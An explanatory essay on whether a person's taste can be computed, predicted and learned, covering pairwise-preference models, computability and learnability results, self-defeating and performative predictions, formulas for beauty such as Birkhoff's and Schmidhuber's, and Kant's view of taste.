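# Can a Person's Taste Be Computed and Predicted? Models of Individual Judgement and What They Reveal About Values

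## A judgement as a function of the person and the thing judged

Models of individual judgement are formulas or computer programs that predict how a particular person will rate things or choose between them. Psychologists have worked on them since at least the 1920s. Online shops and streaming services use them to recommend books and songs, and AI developers train related models on people's preferences and use them to shape what a chatbot writes. All these models treat a judgement as the output of a function, a rule that takes inputs and returns an answer.

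In the smallest case, one listener, Ana, hears songs A and B and picks A. *Music Arena* (Kim, Chi and colleagues, 2025) describes a website where a visitor types a request and two music-generating systems each produce a track. After listening to at least four seconds of each, the visitor votes for A, B, a tie or "both are bad". The listening study in *Benchmarking Music Generation Models and Metrics via Human Preference Studies* (2025) used a simpler version, with two ten-second clips, the question "What music clip do you prefer?" and no option for a tie.

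We can describe Ana's pick with a function if we suppose that she likes each song to some degree and picks the one she likes more. Then "Ana picked A" becomes Liking(Ana, A) > Liking(Ana, B). This assumes that her choice is a comparison of two separate quantities, each of which would exist even if she had heard only that song.

### Two places or one

Everyday speech usually leaves out the person judging. People say "that's a great song", as if greatness belonged to the song the way its length does. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *2-Place and 1-Place Words* (2008) illustrates this mistake with Fred, an artist who paints pulp magazine covers on which a bug-eyed monster carries off a woman. Fred thinks the monster would naturally want her because her skin is soft and its own kind are slimy. Attractiveness is a function of two inputs, the woman and whoever is looking at her, but Fred treats it as a function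 of the woman alone. Writing Liking(song) instead of Liking(person, song) is the same mistake applied to music.

Yudkowsky allows that one-place talk can make sense. In programming, currying means giving a function only some of its inputs to get back a function of the remaining ones. Giving "plus" only the number 2 produces a function that adds 2 to anything. Giving Liking only Ana produces Liking_Ana(song), a one-place function specific to her. Once somebody has spelled out this function in terms of tempo, voice and so on, its definition need not mention Ana. Ben, who can't stand song A, can work out its value on Ana's function and agree with her about the number. It is still a fact about Ana that she judges by this function, while Ben judges by another.

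So the subjectivity of taste is no obstacle, by itself, to computing it. Dependence on the person is dependence on an input.

Current systems differ in whether they take the person as an input. *TuneJury* (2026), a program that scores clips of generated music, treats preference as a probability across a population and doesn't take the listener as an input. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) compares one global ranking of language models, computed from everybody's votes, with a separate ranking for each user. A global function can be badly wrong about individuals. If fifty listeners always choose A and fifty always choose B, the population probability of choosing A is one half, which describes none of them. Often, though, there is too little data about each person to do anything else. The 2025 listening study with the ten-second clips had 7,800 questions about musical preference, but each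 participant answered only three, too few to recover a personal function.

### Circumstances

A function always returns the same output for the same inputs, but a person may judge the same things differently at different times. Choosing between two songs, Ana picks song A on the way to the gym and song B at midnight. No function whose only inputs are Ana and the two songs can fit both choices.

The usual fix is to add context as a third input. Adomavicius, Mobasher and colleagues (2011), in *Context-Aware Recommender Systems*, start with the traditional function from users and items to ratings and add contexts to its inputs. In their example, a customer buys books for her children and books for work, and the first set of purchases may be no use for predicting the second. They acknowledge that a designer can't easily tell in advance which circumstances matter, such as whether a diner's clothing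 affects the choice of restaurant. They also note that film viewers rarely rate the same film several times in different contexts, so the data that would show the effect mostly don't exist. Context also includes how the question is asked. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes preference data as judgements that people make under particular instructions, in a cultural context and under time pressure, and warns against treating them as ground truth.

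If the third input describes the circumstances in enough detail, no two occasions are the same. The claim that judgement is a function then can't be false, but it also predicts nothing. In practice, modellers include a few circumstances they can measure and treat the remaining variation as chance, so the function's output becomes the probability of choosing A.

### Ratings, choices, scores and features

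A rating is a number a person gives to one thing on a fixed scale, and a pairwise choice is a person's pick between two things. *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (Bethi, Jhade and colleagues, 2026) uses ratings from five people who each judged 477 paintings. They rated beauty and liking separately, each from 0 to 10, because people may like a painting they don't find beautiful.

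Ratings record how much a person likes something, which a single choice doesn't. But people use scales differently, so one person's 7 may be another's 9. Choices avoid this problem because each person compares the items by their own standard. Choices may also be quicker. In a trial with five participants, Bethi and colleagues measured 10.71 seconds per item for comparisons and 27.28 for ratings. Researchers can convert ratings into choices, though they can't recover two ratings from a single choice. To train one of their models, Bethi and colleagues treated the higher-rated painting in each pair as the chosen one and discarded ties.

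A score is a number that a model assigns to a thing so that things with higher scores are more likely to be chosen over things with lower ones. Statisticians can't observe scores directly, so they infer them from ratings or choices.

Features are measured properties of the thing judged. For the paintings, one set of features was eleven hand-designed measures, including average brightness, the spread of hues and left–right symmetry. The other was 2,048 numbers that ResNet-50, a neural network trained to recognise images, computed from each picture. A rule that turns features into scores extends Ana's list of scores to songs she has never heard. The simplest such rule is a weighted sum, which the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Bradley Terry model* gives as a standard extension of the formula below. Suppose Ana's score for a song is 0.4 for every 60 beats per minute, plus 0.4 if somebody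 sings. A sung track at 120 beats per minute scores 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2, and an instrumental at 60 scores 0.4.

### From scores to the probability of a choice

Inconsistency is what makes scores measurable. In 1927 the Chicago psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, started from the observation that one person, comparing the same two weights or handwriting samples on different occasions, gives different answers. He inferred that a person's inner response to each sample fluctuates around a most common value, and that on any occasion the person picks whichever sample happens to produce the higher response. If two samples lie far apart on the inner scale, the same one wins nearly every time. If they are close, the wins are nearly even. The proportion of wins therefore measures the distance:

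$$S_1 - S_2 = x_{12}\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2r\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

Here $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the most common values for the two samples, and $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the spreads of the responses around them. The term $x_{12}$ converts the proportion of wins into standard deviations of a normal curve (0 for an even split, about 0.5 for 69%), and $r$ is the correlation between the two responses. Thurstone illustrates $r$ with an observer in a generous mood, who sees more merit than usual in both handwriting samples, so the two responses rise together. The same mood would raise both of Ana's ratings but have little effect on her choice. A trip to the gym could change her choice, because it favours the faster song.

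For rough work, Thurstone assumed equal spreads and no correlation, which reduces the law to $S_1 - S_2 = 1.41\,x_{12}$, with the common spread as the unit. He later called this unit "frankly subjective" in *The Measurement of Value*, but pointed out that the method still allows formal checks of internal consistency, which the numbers can fail. The law originally described one person's judgements. *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences* describes its ideal application as a single observer judging every pair several hundred times. Few people will judge pairs of songs that many times, and pooling many people's single judgements, which Thurstone allowed as a further assumption, became a common substitute.

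Most present-day work uses a close relative, the Bradley–Terry model. As Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, recount, Ernst Zermelo published it in 1928 for rating chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952. If song A has score $s_A$ and song B has score $s_B$, then

$$P(\text{A chosen over B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

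Ana's scores of 1.2 and 0.4 differ by 0.8, so under Bradley–Terry the probability that she picks A is $1/(1 + e^{-0.8})$, about 0.69, or odds of $e^{0.8}$, roughly 2.2 to 1. In Thurstone's simplified version, a 69% win rate corresponds to a gap of about 0.70 spreads. Doubling the gap in each model raises the probability to 0.83 under Bradley–Terry and 0.84 under Thurstone. Hamilton and colleagues likewise note that the two models usually produce very similar fits.

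The formula uses only the gap between the two scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same 0.69. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) note in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that comparisons determine scores only up to an added constant. Two songs that Ana loves can therefore have the same gap as two songs that she loathes, and however often she chooses between the songs in each pair, her choices won't show which pair she loves. Music Arena's "both are bad" button records this missing information.

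The formula also predicts choices between pairs that nobody has tested. If a third song, C, has a score of −0.3, Ana should pick B over C at odds of about 2 to 1. Multiplying those odds by her odds of picking A over B gives odds of about 4.5 to 1 for A over C, so she should pick A 82% of the time. To fit the model, a program finds the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. This requires some inconsistency in Ana's choices. If she picks A every time, a larger gap always fits slightly better, and the best estimate grows without limit.

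*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four assumptions of the Bradley–Terry model: preferences run in a consistent order, a single number captures them, only differences between scores matter, and who is judging doesn't matter. Real data often violate these assumptions. The last, at least, is easy to fix by giving each person their own scores. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) does this by fitting a separate Bradley–Terry function to each user's choices. In Yudkowsky's terms, the result is a collection of curried functions, one per person.

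### Four questions that people run together

Suppose such a model gives Ana a 0.69 probability of picking A, and over a hundred occasions she picks A 69 times. The claim that someone has computed Ana's taste could mean at least four things, and evidence for one of them can be very weak evidence for the others.

One question is whether a person's judgement function is computable, meaning that some program halts on every input and gives the right output. The function can be computable even if nobody is able to find such a program.

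In practice, the function has to be learned from a feasible number of judgements. A collection of 1,000 songs contains 499,500 pairs, and at twenty seconds of listening per pair, Ana would need nearly four months without sleep to judge each pair once. Giving each song a score reduces the unknowns from half a million probabilities to a thousand numbers, and using features can reduce them to a handful of weights, but these reductions depend on the assumptions above. Pukdee and colleagues find that the number of comparisons needed depends on the margin, which is roughly how decisive the preferences are, and on how well the comparisons connect the items. If Ana only ever compares jazz with jazz and metal with metal, her judgements can't show how far apart the scores of the two genres are. Her own inconsistency also limits how well any predictor can do, and this limit is called the noise ceiling.

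A model can also predict Ana's judgements without explaining how she makes them. Bethi and colleagues cite an earlier model that correctly predicted about 74% of choices among 30 music tracks, where guessing would give 50%. That accuracy doesn't show how listeners choose, since two programs that work quite differently can produce the same answers. It may not even depend on anything personal to the listener. *A Controlled Audit of Personal AI Memory for Rating Prediction* (2026) points out that a model can put one user's items in fairly good order simply by placing popular items above unpopular ones.

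Ana may pick song A because it moves her, because it is familiar, or because a friend is in the room. A predictor could be right every time without distinguishing these reasons, so its accuracy wouldn't show what she values. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, some behavioural economists even doubt that preferences are anything more than a tool researchers use to study habits, norms and duties indirectly.

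This last question is the subject of value learning, the attempt to infer what people want or care about from their choices, ratings and statements, so that an AI system can act on it. The reference page *Value Learning* traces the proposal to a 2011 paper by Daniel Dewey, in which an artificial agent considers many possible sets of values and weighs each by its likelihood. Researchers start from choices and ratings largely because those are the records available. A research brief from IEAI (2026), an AI ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich, contrasts revealed preferences, which show in what people actually choose, with ideal preferences, which people would have if they were rational and informed; only revealed preferences leave a record to train on. Another reason is that economics already had a theory that behaviour reveals goals. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*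 (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 82% used preferences as a substitute for values, while 79% never defined or described what they meant by values. How much that substitution matters depends on how ambitious the project is. In *What is narrow value learning?* the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah distinguishes narrow systems, which behave as someone wants within one domain, such as working out what food they like, from systems meant to recover the criteria by which people judge any situation, including situations that nobody has met yet. A model of Ana's taste in songs is narrow in this sense.

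## Whether such a function can be computed, and whether it can be learned

A function is computable if there exists a program that gives the right outputs, whether or not anybody can find it. There is no limit on how long the program runs before halting or how much memory it uses. Such limits belong to computational complexity, which Lopez-Wild distinguishes from computability in *A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem*. As an extreme example, Ana's verdict on the last song she will ever hear is already computable in this technical sense, because either the program "print yes" or the program "print no" gives it correctly, although nobody can tell which.

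### The lookup table

The same trick works for all of Ana's taste at once, provided recordings have a maximum length. A five-minute stereo recording at CD quality consists of about 423 million binary digits, so there are finitely many such recordings, although their number has about 127 million digits. In principle, a table could list every pair of recordings with Ana's pick beside it, and a program that finds the right row and prints the pick computes her judgement function. *Computability of Preference, Utility, and Demand* (Richter and Wong, 1996) uses the general fact, in a footnote about shoppers, that a function with finitely many inputs is always computable because some polynomial passes through any finite list of points.

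The argument holds even though Ana is inconsistent. If she picks song A over song B 69% of the time, the table can hold 0.69 instead of a letter. Even if the exact probability had endless digits that no program could generate, the table could hold the first six decimal places, and no experiment on one listener would detect the difference. But the table can't supply her pick on a particular evening if that pick really depends on chance.

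The table can include circumstances as extra columns, as long as their descriptions also have a maximum length. It assumes that Ana's verdicts are fixed, so if her taste changes next year, she will need a new table.

Computability doesn't distinguish a taste with a pattern from a taste without one. Suppose a man tosses a coin for every pair of recordings, writes down the results and sticks to them for life. His choices are computable because they can be listed in a table, just as Ana's can, but reading a million rows of his table wouldn't help anyone predict the next row.

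### What a non-computable taste would require

The best-known argument that the mind can't be computed comes from the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose. He starts from Gödel's theorem that, for any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic, there is a true statement that can't be proved from those rules. Penrose holds that human mathematicians can see that such statements are true, and that their understanding therefore can't be a matter of following any set of rules. He looks for non-computable physics in the brain to explain it.

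Most logicians reject the argument. Even if it is right, it concerns mathematical insight, so a critic would still have to show that the same faculty affects which song somebody prefers. The critic would also need infinitely many songs, because the table works for any finite collection, whatever the physics of the brain. And a computable approximation might do almost as well. In *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, Dorst considers the possibility that no program can compute the future of the universe from its laws, and replies that there are probably still computable approximations that are accurate over limited periods.

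Richter and Wong show what difference an infinite domain makes. Their consumer chooses between bundles of goods, and the quantity of each good can be any number whose digits a program can generate. There are infinitely many bundles, so a table can't list all the consumer's preferences. They call a preference computable if an algorithm, given the programs for two bundles, can confirm that the consumer strictly prefers the first whenever she does. This is weaker than the usual definition because the algorithm may run forever when she doesn't.

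The weaker demand is necessary because indifference is not computable in general. Suppose Ana prefers whichever bottle holds more wine. A program comparing 0.75 litres with 0.7501 finds the difference at the fourth decimal place. If the two bottles hold exactly the same amount, it keeps finding matching digits and can never establish that the rest will match. Richter and Wong prove that every computable preference nevertheless has a computable utility function, a rule that gives preferred bundles higher scores. They could not use the textbook construction, because it requires determining when the consumer is indifferent.

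A computable preference in this setting also has no sudden jumps. If Ana strictly prefers one bundle to another, a small enough change to either won't change her preference. This rules out some ordinary tastes, such as liking every track at 120 beats per minute or faster and disliking every slower one. If tempo can take any value, no program can decide whether she likes a track at exactly 120, because it would have to check infinitely many decimals to rule out a slightly slower tempo.

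This limit is less serious than it seems, because digital recordings and human hearing both have finite precision. To use Richter and Wong's results as an objection to computing a person's taste, someone would have to show that people's verdicts depend on differences smaller than any fixed precision, or on recordings of unlimited length. No record of actual choices could show this for a consistent shopper, because Richter and Wong prove that some computable utility function fits any finite set of purchases that uses up the budget each time and never implies a cycle of preferences.

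Neither Richter and Wong nor Lopez-Wild is sceptical about computing taste. In the abstract of *Computability, Definability, and Bounded Rationality*, Richter and Wong treat computability as a limit on the person choosing: "I can't use a preference that I can't compute." Lopez-Wild thinks that humans and other animals are most likely computable agents. That seems right, but it doesn't settle whether anybody could find the program that computes a person's taste.

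### Why prediction needs structure

Somebody has to fill in the table. Suppose Ana has a fixed ranking of 100 songs, never contradicts herself, and answers only questions of the form "do you prefer this one to that one?" There are 100! possible rankings (100 × 99 × 98 and so on down to 1), a number with 158 digits. An answer can't be sure of eliminating more than half of the rankings still in play, so any method that always recovers the full ranking must sometimes ask at least

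$$\log_2(100!) \approx 524.8$$

questions, which means 525. A simple method comes close. It places the songs one at a time, comparing each new song with the middle of the range where it could still belong, and never needs more than 573 comparisons. Asking about all 4,950 pairs would be wasteful. Even so, at twenty seconds per comparison, 525 questions take almost three hours.

Then two new songs come out. If songs are unrelated to one another, Ana's three hours of answers don't help predict which of the two she will prefer. Every prediction about an untried pair has to assume that something carries over from the songs she has judged, such as a liking for fast tempos or sung vocals. Other people's ratings can also show how songs are related, which is how a recommender can begin to work with ten or twenty ratings from a new user.

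Learning theory makes precise how much structure a class of tastes needs to be learnable. Suppose a program builds a prediction rule from Ana's answers to $n$ questions drawn at random from some source, and the modeller assumes that her taste belongs to a certain class. The class is learnable if, for any error rate $\varepsilon$ and any risk of failure $\delta$, there is some $n$ large enough that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the rule errs on no more than a share $\varepsilon$ of new questions from the same source. The same $n$ must work for every taste in the class and every source of questions. The smallest such $n$ is the sample complexity.

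This number depends on how flexible the class is. The standard measure of flexibility is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the size of the largest set of yes/no questions for which every possible pattern of answers fits some taste in the class. Basu and Echenique (2020), in *On the falsifiability and learnability of decision theories*, explain it with a theorist who designs an experiment to support her own theory. If the experiment has few enough questions, she can choose them so that the theory fits whatever the subject answers. The VC dimension is the largest number of questions for which she can do this.

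Suppose Ben has one ideal tempo and always picks the track closer to it. He chooses between tracks at 80 and 100 beats per minute, and then between tracks at 120 and 140. Picking 80 would mean his ideal is below 90, and picking 140 would mean it is above 130, so he can't do both. Any other two questions also have an impossible pattern of answers, so the VC dimension is 1. A few well-chosen questions will locate his ideal quite closely.

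If Ben's liking doesn't have to fall off equally fast on both sides of his ideal, the VC dimension is infinite. With an ideal of 120, he could choose between 110 and 130, between 100 and 140, and between 90 and 150 in any of the eight possible patterns, because at each step his liking can fall a little more on one side or the other. The same is true however many such pairs are added. Basu and Echenique offer single-peaked preferences in general as an example with a finite VC dimension, but their argument assumes that someone who picks the lower of two values has a peak below both, which needn't be so. The example seems to require that liking fall off equally fast on both sides.

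Knowing only that Ana is perfectly consistent would never be enough to predict her choices between new songs. If she is given any number of pairs with no song in common, some complete and consistent ranking will agree with her answers, whatever they are. The class of all such rankings therefore has infinite VC dimension when the supply of songs is unlimited. By a theorem that Basu and Echenique adapt to preferences, a class is learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite, so this class can't be learned.

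### What flexibility costs

For a learnable class, the sample complexity is of the order of

$$\frac{\text{VC dimension} + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

The weighted sums in the previous section have a VC dimension of at most the number of features. If we ignore the constant factor, reaching a 10% error rate with 95% confidence then takes about 50 comparisons for two features, 140 for the eleven hand-designed measures of paintings that Bethi and colleagues used, and 20,500 for the 2,048 numbers from their neural network. That last figure is too many comparisons to ask of one person, so modellers with that many features have to restrict the weights further, for instance by keeping most of them near zero.

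These figures cover the worst source of questions and the hardest taste in the class to learn, so real cases are usually easier. But the figures are too optimistic in assuming that Ana never contradicts herself and that her taste really is a weighted sum of those features. If her answers are noisy, the general guarantee has $\varepsilon^2$ in place of $\varepsilon$ in the denominator, so the last few points of accuracy require many more answers.

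Basu and Echenique apply the measure to theories of how people choose between bets. Under expected utility, a person assigns a probability to each possible state of the world and scores a bet by its average payoff. The theory's VC dimension grows linearly with the number of states, and with ten states, eleven questions are enough for some pattern of answers to contradict it. But some people avoid bets with unknown odds in ways that no single assignment of probabilities can explain, so economists have proposed less restrictive theories. In Choquet expected utility, a person's confidence in "rain or snow" needn't equal their confidence in rain plus their confidence in snow. This raises the required sample to more than 250 observations for ten states and more than 180,000 for twenty. In max–min expected utility, a person can hold many probability estimates at once and judge each bet by the worst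 of them. With three or more states, this theory can't be learned from any amount of data.

Economists moved to the looser theories because they fit behaviour that expected utility can't, but that flexibility is partly what makes them hard to learn. Restricting the theories can make them learnable. Basu and Echenique note that max–min has a finite VC dimension if the complexity of the set of probability estimates is capped. They also warn against judging learnability by the number of parameters, since a model with a single parameter can have an infinite VC dimension.

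*Learning from revealed preference* (Beigman and Vohra, 2006) studies how well a consumer's purchases can be forecast from past prices and purchases. The class of all demand functions, meaning all the ways in which purchases might depend on prices and budget, is not learnable, but some useful narrower classes are. Together with Richter and Wong's result, this illustrates the gap between computing and learning. Every consistent shopping history has a computable explanation, but it usually has many, and they predict different future purchases.

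### Does a model of taste need a model of the mind?

In a discussion on the forum LessWrong prompted by someone's failure to enjoy Beethoven's *Great Fugue*, a commenter trained in music performance and scholarship doubted that musical taste has any usable structure. He argued that so many aspects of culture and individual psychology create music that a mathematical model of our responses to it can't be much simpler than a complete model of the human mind, biology and culture. People do agree about some pieces, but he expected reliable agreement only among people who are alike and share a lot of culture.

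One of his examples makes the claim plausible. A listener likes Wagner's music partly because he believes that Wagner was a morally upright man. To predict how this listener will respond to the music after reading a biography of Wagner, a model has to represent what he believes about Wagner and how much he cares about Wagner's morals. In a harder case, whether Ana enjoys a comic song may depend on whether she gets the joke. A song can be about anything, so a model that correctly predicts her response to every possible song would have to represent roughly what she knows.

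This is probably correct for complete models, but a useful predictor need not be nearly as complicated, because it can make some mistakes. In the definition of learnability, $\varepsilon$ is an average over the questions that actually come up. If a person's judgement of one song in fifty depends on a joke or a biography, a model that ignores these and guesses on those songs loses about one percentage point of accuracy on otherwise predictable choices. The earlier model predicted about 74% of choices among 30 music tracks without being anything like a model of a mind.

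The original poster replied with a sketch of such a predictor: a statistical model with levels for human biology, for a culture, for the fans of a kind of music, and for the individual. Each successive level makes the model more precise but has less data behind it. The design is sensible, and it allows data to settle the disagreement. The scholar's argument would count against useful prediction if accuracy stayed near chance until a model became enormously complicated, but the 74% already suggests otherwise. His argument does give reason to expect the final improvements to be very hard, and to distrust a predictor on songs unlike the ones it learned from, which the guarantee never covered.

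### Predictions that Ana hears about

If somebody tells Ana what the model predicts, she may do the opposite out of spite. The philosopher Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, built an argument on such people, whom he called contrapredictive. Suppose that playing song A is worth 3 to Ana, playing song B is worth 1, and proving the model wrong adds $u$. If $u$ is more than 2, she will always play the song the model didn't predict.

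Scriven claims that keeping the prediction secret can fail to solve this problem. Suppose Ana knows everything the predictor knows about her and can work out what follows from it before she has to choose. If the information implies that she will pick A, she can discover this too, and picks B. So the information implies either a false prediction or none. Scriven anticipated the reply that the predictor can simply predict the opposite, but Ana can reproduce the final prediction however many times it has been reversed. And if she has a hundred songs to choose from, knowing that she will avoid one of them says little about which she will pick.

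The following year, Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, found that this argument tacitly assumes that Ana and the predictor can both finish their calculations. To predict Ana, the predictor must work out the result of her calculation, which consists of reproducing the predictor's, so the more one of them calculates, the more the other has to. Either could finish against a given opponent if it had enough computing power, but Scriven needs both to finish in the same pairing, and Lewis and Richardson see no reason to think that is possible. If only the predictor finishes, the secret prediction comes true. If the predictor doesn't finish, it can only guess, but this results from a lack of computing power rather than anything special about human choice.

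Their reply seems to me to defeat the secret version of the argument. It doesn't address announced predictions, because Ana has nothing to calculate once she hears the prediction. But an announced prediction can fail even for a very simple machine. Dorst describes a device with a red light and a green light. It receives a prediction of which light it will turn on, then turns on the other one. A few lines of code can compute its behaviour perfectly, and an onlooker who knows the prediction can say which light will come on. The announcement is another input to the function, like the gym or the late hour. The predictor fails because it has to choose an input that equals the output, and no such input exists for this device.

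A forecaster can get round this by announcing a probability. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, retell an argument that the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, published in 1954. Let $p$ be the announced probability that Ana picks A, and let $R(p)$ be the probability that she does so after hearing it. The forecast is correct if $R(p) = p$. Such a $p$ must exist if $R$ is continuous, meaning that a small change in the announcement makes only a small change in her behaviour. At $p = 0$ the true probability can't be lower than the announced one, and at $p = 1$ it can't be higher, so the two must be equal for some $p$ from 0 to 1.

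Suppose Ana is mildly contrary, with $R(p) = 0.9 - 0.5p$. If the forecaster announces 69%, she picks A only 55.5% of the time. But if the forecaster announces 60%, she picks A 60% of the time, so the forecast is correct even though she heard it and reacted to it.

Scriven thought that a contrarian could defeat statistical forecasts just as easily by reversing the probabilities, for example by picking A 30% of the time when the forecast is 70%. This rule fails when the forecast is 50%, because the contrarian then picks A 50% of the time and the forecast is correct. To make every forecast wrong, Ana needs a discontinuous $R$. She can get one by always picking A when the announced probability of A is below 50% and always picking B when it is 50% or more.

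A correct public prediction may also exist without anyone being able to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster has to know the whole response function, including how far people will believe the forecast. Jordan (1980) found in *On the predictability of economic events* that, for markets, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses a very narrow class of data.

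*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) removes the need for continuity and for knowing $R$ in advance. The forecaster makes announcements, observes what people do, and arrives at a rule for choosing announcements partly at random. For the jumping Ana, such a rule could announce 49% or 51% with equal chance. She picks A after every 49% and B after every 51%, so she picks A half the time and the announcements average 50%. The forecasts therefore pass any test that treats 49% and 51% almost alike. They are useless all the same, and Perdomo proves that forecasts can pass every test of this kind while explaining none of the variation in what people do. A private model could have predicted Ana perfectly if she always picks A when she hears no forecast.

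A forecaster also may not want to announce the self-consistent number. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) studies payment schemes that reward honest probabilities when forecasts don't influence events. When forecasts do influence events, the best-paid forecast can differ from the self-consistent one, even if only one self-consistent forecast exists. For the mildly contrary Ana, announcing the self-consistent 60% gives an average penalty of 0.24 under the usual squared-error rule. Announcing 57.5% is less accurate but lowers the penalty slightly, to 0.239, because it nudges her true probability up to about 61%, and outcomes further from an even split are easier to forecast. Recommendations give a service the same kind of opportunity to make people more predictable, since putting a song at the top of the screen makes people more likely to play it.

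## Whether taste follows rules or fits on a single scale

The boldest pattern a model of Ana's taste could assume is a single formula for everything people find beautiful. Philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century that no such formula can exist, and some argue that nobody can rank certain works against each other. Both claims could matter for a program that scores each of Ana's songs.

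### Formulas for beauty

In 1933 the American mathematician George Birkhoff proposed that the beauty of an object equals its order divided by its complexity. Complexity, as Douchová explains in *Birkhoff's Aesthetic Measure* (2015), stands for the effort of attention that the object demands, and order for the symmetry and harmony that reward the effort. Birkhoff defined both quantities separately for each class of objects. For polygons, his formula is

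$$M = \frac{O}{C} = \frac{V + E + R + HV - F}{C}$$

$C$ counts the straight lines on which the edges lie. $V$ is 1 if the left half mirrors the right, and $E$ is 1 if the shape looks balanced. $R$ adds points for rotational symmetry, $HV$ adds points for edges that follow a grid of horizontal and vertical lines, and $F$ subtracts points for flaws such as very sharp angles. An upright square gets (1 + 1 + 2 + 2 − 0)/4 = 1.5. The same square standing on one corner fits the grid less well and gets 1.25. No other polygon reaches 1.5, so by this measure the upright square would be the best. Birkhoff warned that such mathematics becomes "a mere game if carried too far".

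Birkhoff deliberately left out the observer, so in Yudkowsky's terms he treated beauty as a one-place function. His formula also ignores many differences between objects. Apart from near-squares and very narrow strips, every upright rectangle gets the same score, 1.25. Yet the nineteenth-century psychologist Gustav Fechner had reported that people prefer rectangles whose sides are in the golden ratio, about 1.62 to 1.

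Birkhoff's measure shows the same weakness with vases. For *On the beauty of vases* (2023), Hübner and Ufken had 60 people rate the beauty of 25 simple vase shapes that differed in width and curvature. The measure took only two values across all 25, while people's ratings depended on both the proportions and the curvature of the outline. Birkhoff had discussed curvature but left it out of the measure. Earlier tests had also found little support for the measure. Douchová cautions that those tests asked people what they preferred, whereas Birkhoff wanted to measure something in the object itself. That distinction may defend his theory of beauty, but it doesn't make the measure more useful for predicting preferences. A later review, *Order, Complexity, and Aesthetic Appreciation*, finds the literature on how order and complexity affect appreciation diffuse and contradictory.

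The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber puts the observer back into the formula. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, imagines an observer who keeps trying to compress everything it has seen and heard, which means finding regularities that let it store the same data in fewer bits. Among comparable things, the one with the shortest encoding is the most beautiful to that observer. A thing is interesting only while its encoding is still getting shorter:

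$$I(D, O(t)) \sim \frac{\partial B(D, O(t))}{\partial t}$$

Here $D$ is the thing observed, $O(t)$ is the state of the observer at time $t$, $B$ is beauty and $I$ is interestingness. Suppose a new song would take up 10,000 bits in Ana's memory, then 7,000 after one hearing and 6,500 after two or three. The first hearing saves 3,000 bits, the second saves 500 and the third saves none, so by then the song is as beautiful to her as it will get and no longer interests her.

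On this theory, Ana's next song should be strange enough to contain a pattern she doesn't know and familiar enough for her to find that pattern quickly. Schmidhuber thinks this also explains why people who have studied twelve-tone music tend to like Schönberg more than people who haven't. He sets aside pleasures from other sources, such as a song's association with a first kiss. The theory uses only the length of the description that Ana's own brain achieves for a recording, not the length of the shortest possible description, which isn't computable in general.

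Ana has to choose a song before she knows how much she will get out of it. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, therefore redefine interestingness as expected future progress. They prove that, under certain assumptions about how the data arise, this expectation shrinks exponentially as the search continues without a new breakthrough. They confirmed the trend in experiments on three simple computing systems but didn't test listeners.

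One way to test the theory is to imagine music that maximises compression progress. A piece that states a theme and then elaborates it would do badly, because the opening reveals most of what there is to compress. A better piece would sound like noise until the listener discovered that it consisted of random variations on a simple statistical pattern. It would then introduce new patterns as fast as she could absorb them. Yudkowsky, who works on AI safety at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a more extreme case in the institute's *AI Alignment*, the transcript of a 2016 talk. A device encrypts a long, regular stream of ones and zeros so that it looks random, and then reveals the key. The whole stream becomes compressible at once, but few people would enjoy the experience.

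Looks (2010) makes the same complaint in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* and adds that people want rewards spaced out so they don't tire of them too soon. And many people happily replay songs they know by heart.

These cases refute compression progress as a complete account of what people like, but they are weaker evidence against using it as one feature among several. Hardly any recorded song resembles an encrypted bit stream, and how much Ana has left to learn from a song might still help predict whether she plays it again. Schmidhuber suggested testing the idea directly by having people learn to anticipate patterned sequences and report whether their pleasure peaks when their predictions are improving fastest.

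### Can anyone prove that a song is beautiful?

Immanuel Kant argues in *The Critique of Judgement* (1790) that every such formula is bound to fail, and calls the search for a universal criterion of beauty "throwing away labour". A principle of taste would have to work as the premise of a proof: everything with certain features is beautiful, this poem has those features, so this poem is beautiful. Kant thinks this is impossible because a person has to feel the pleasure directly and can't be argued into it. If a poet shows him that a poem he dislikes obeys all the famous critics' rules, he will stop his ears and sooner believe that the rules are wrong. If a cook tells him that a dish contains only ingredients he likes, he will still taste it before judging. He also thinks that the approval of a hundred other people proves nothing.

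Kant's idea of taste was narrower than liking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Judgment*, he required a judgement of taste to be both subjective and universal, so a person making one relies on their own pleasure but claims everyone's agreement. Ana expects Ben to agree when she says that a flower is beautiful, but not when she says that she likes its smell. Most of the ratings and choices used to train models of taste are closer to her remark about the smell.

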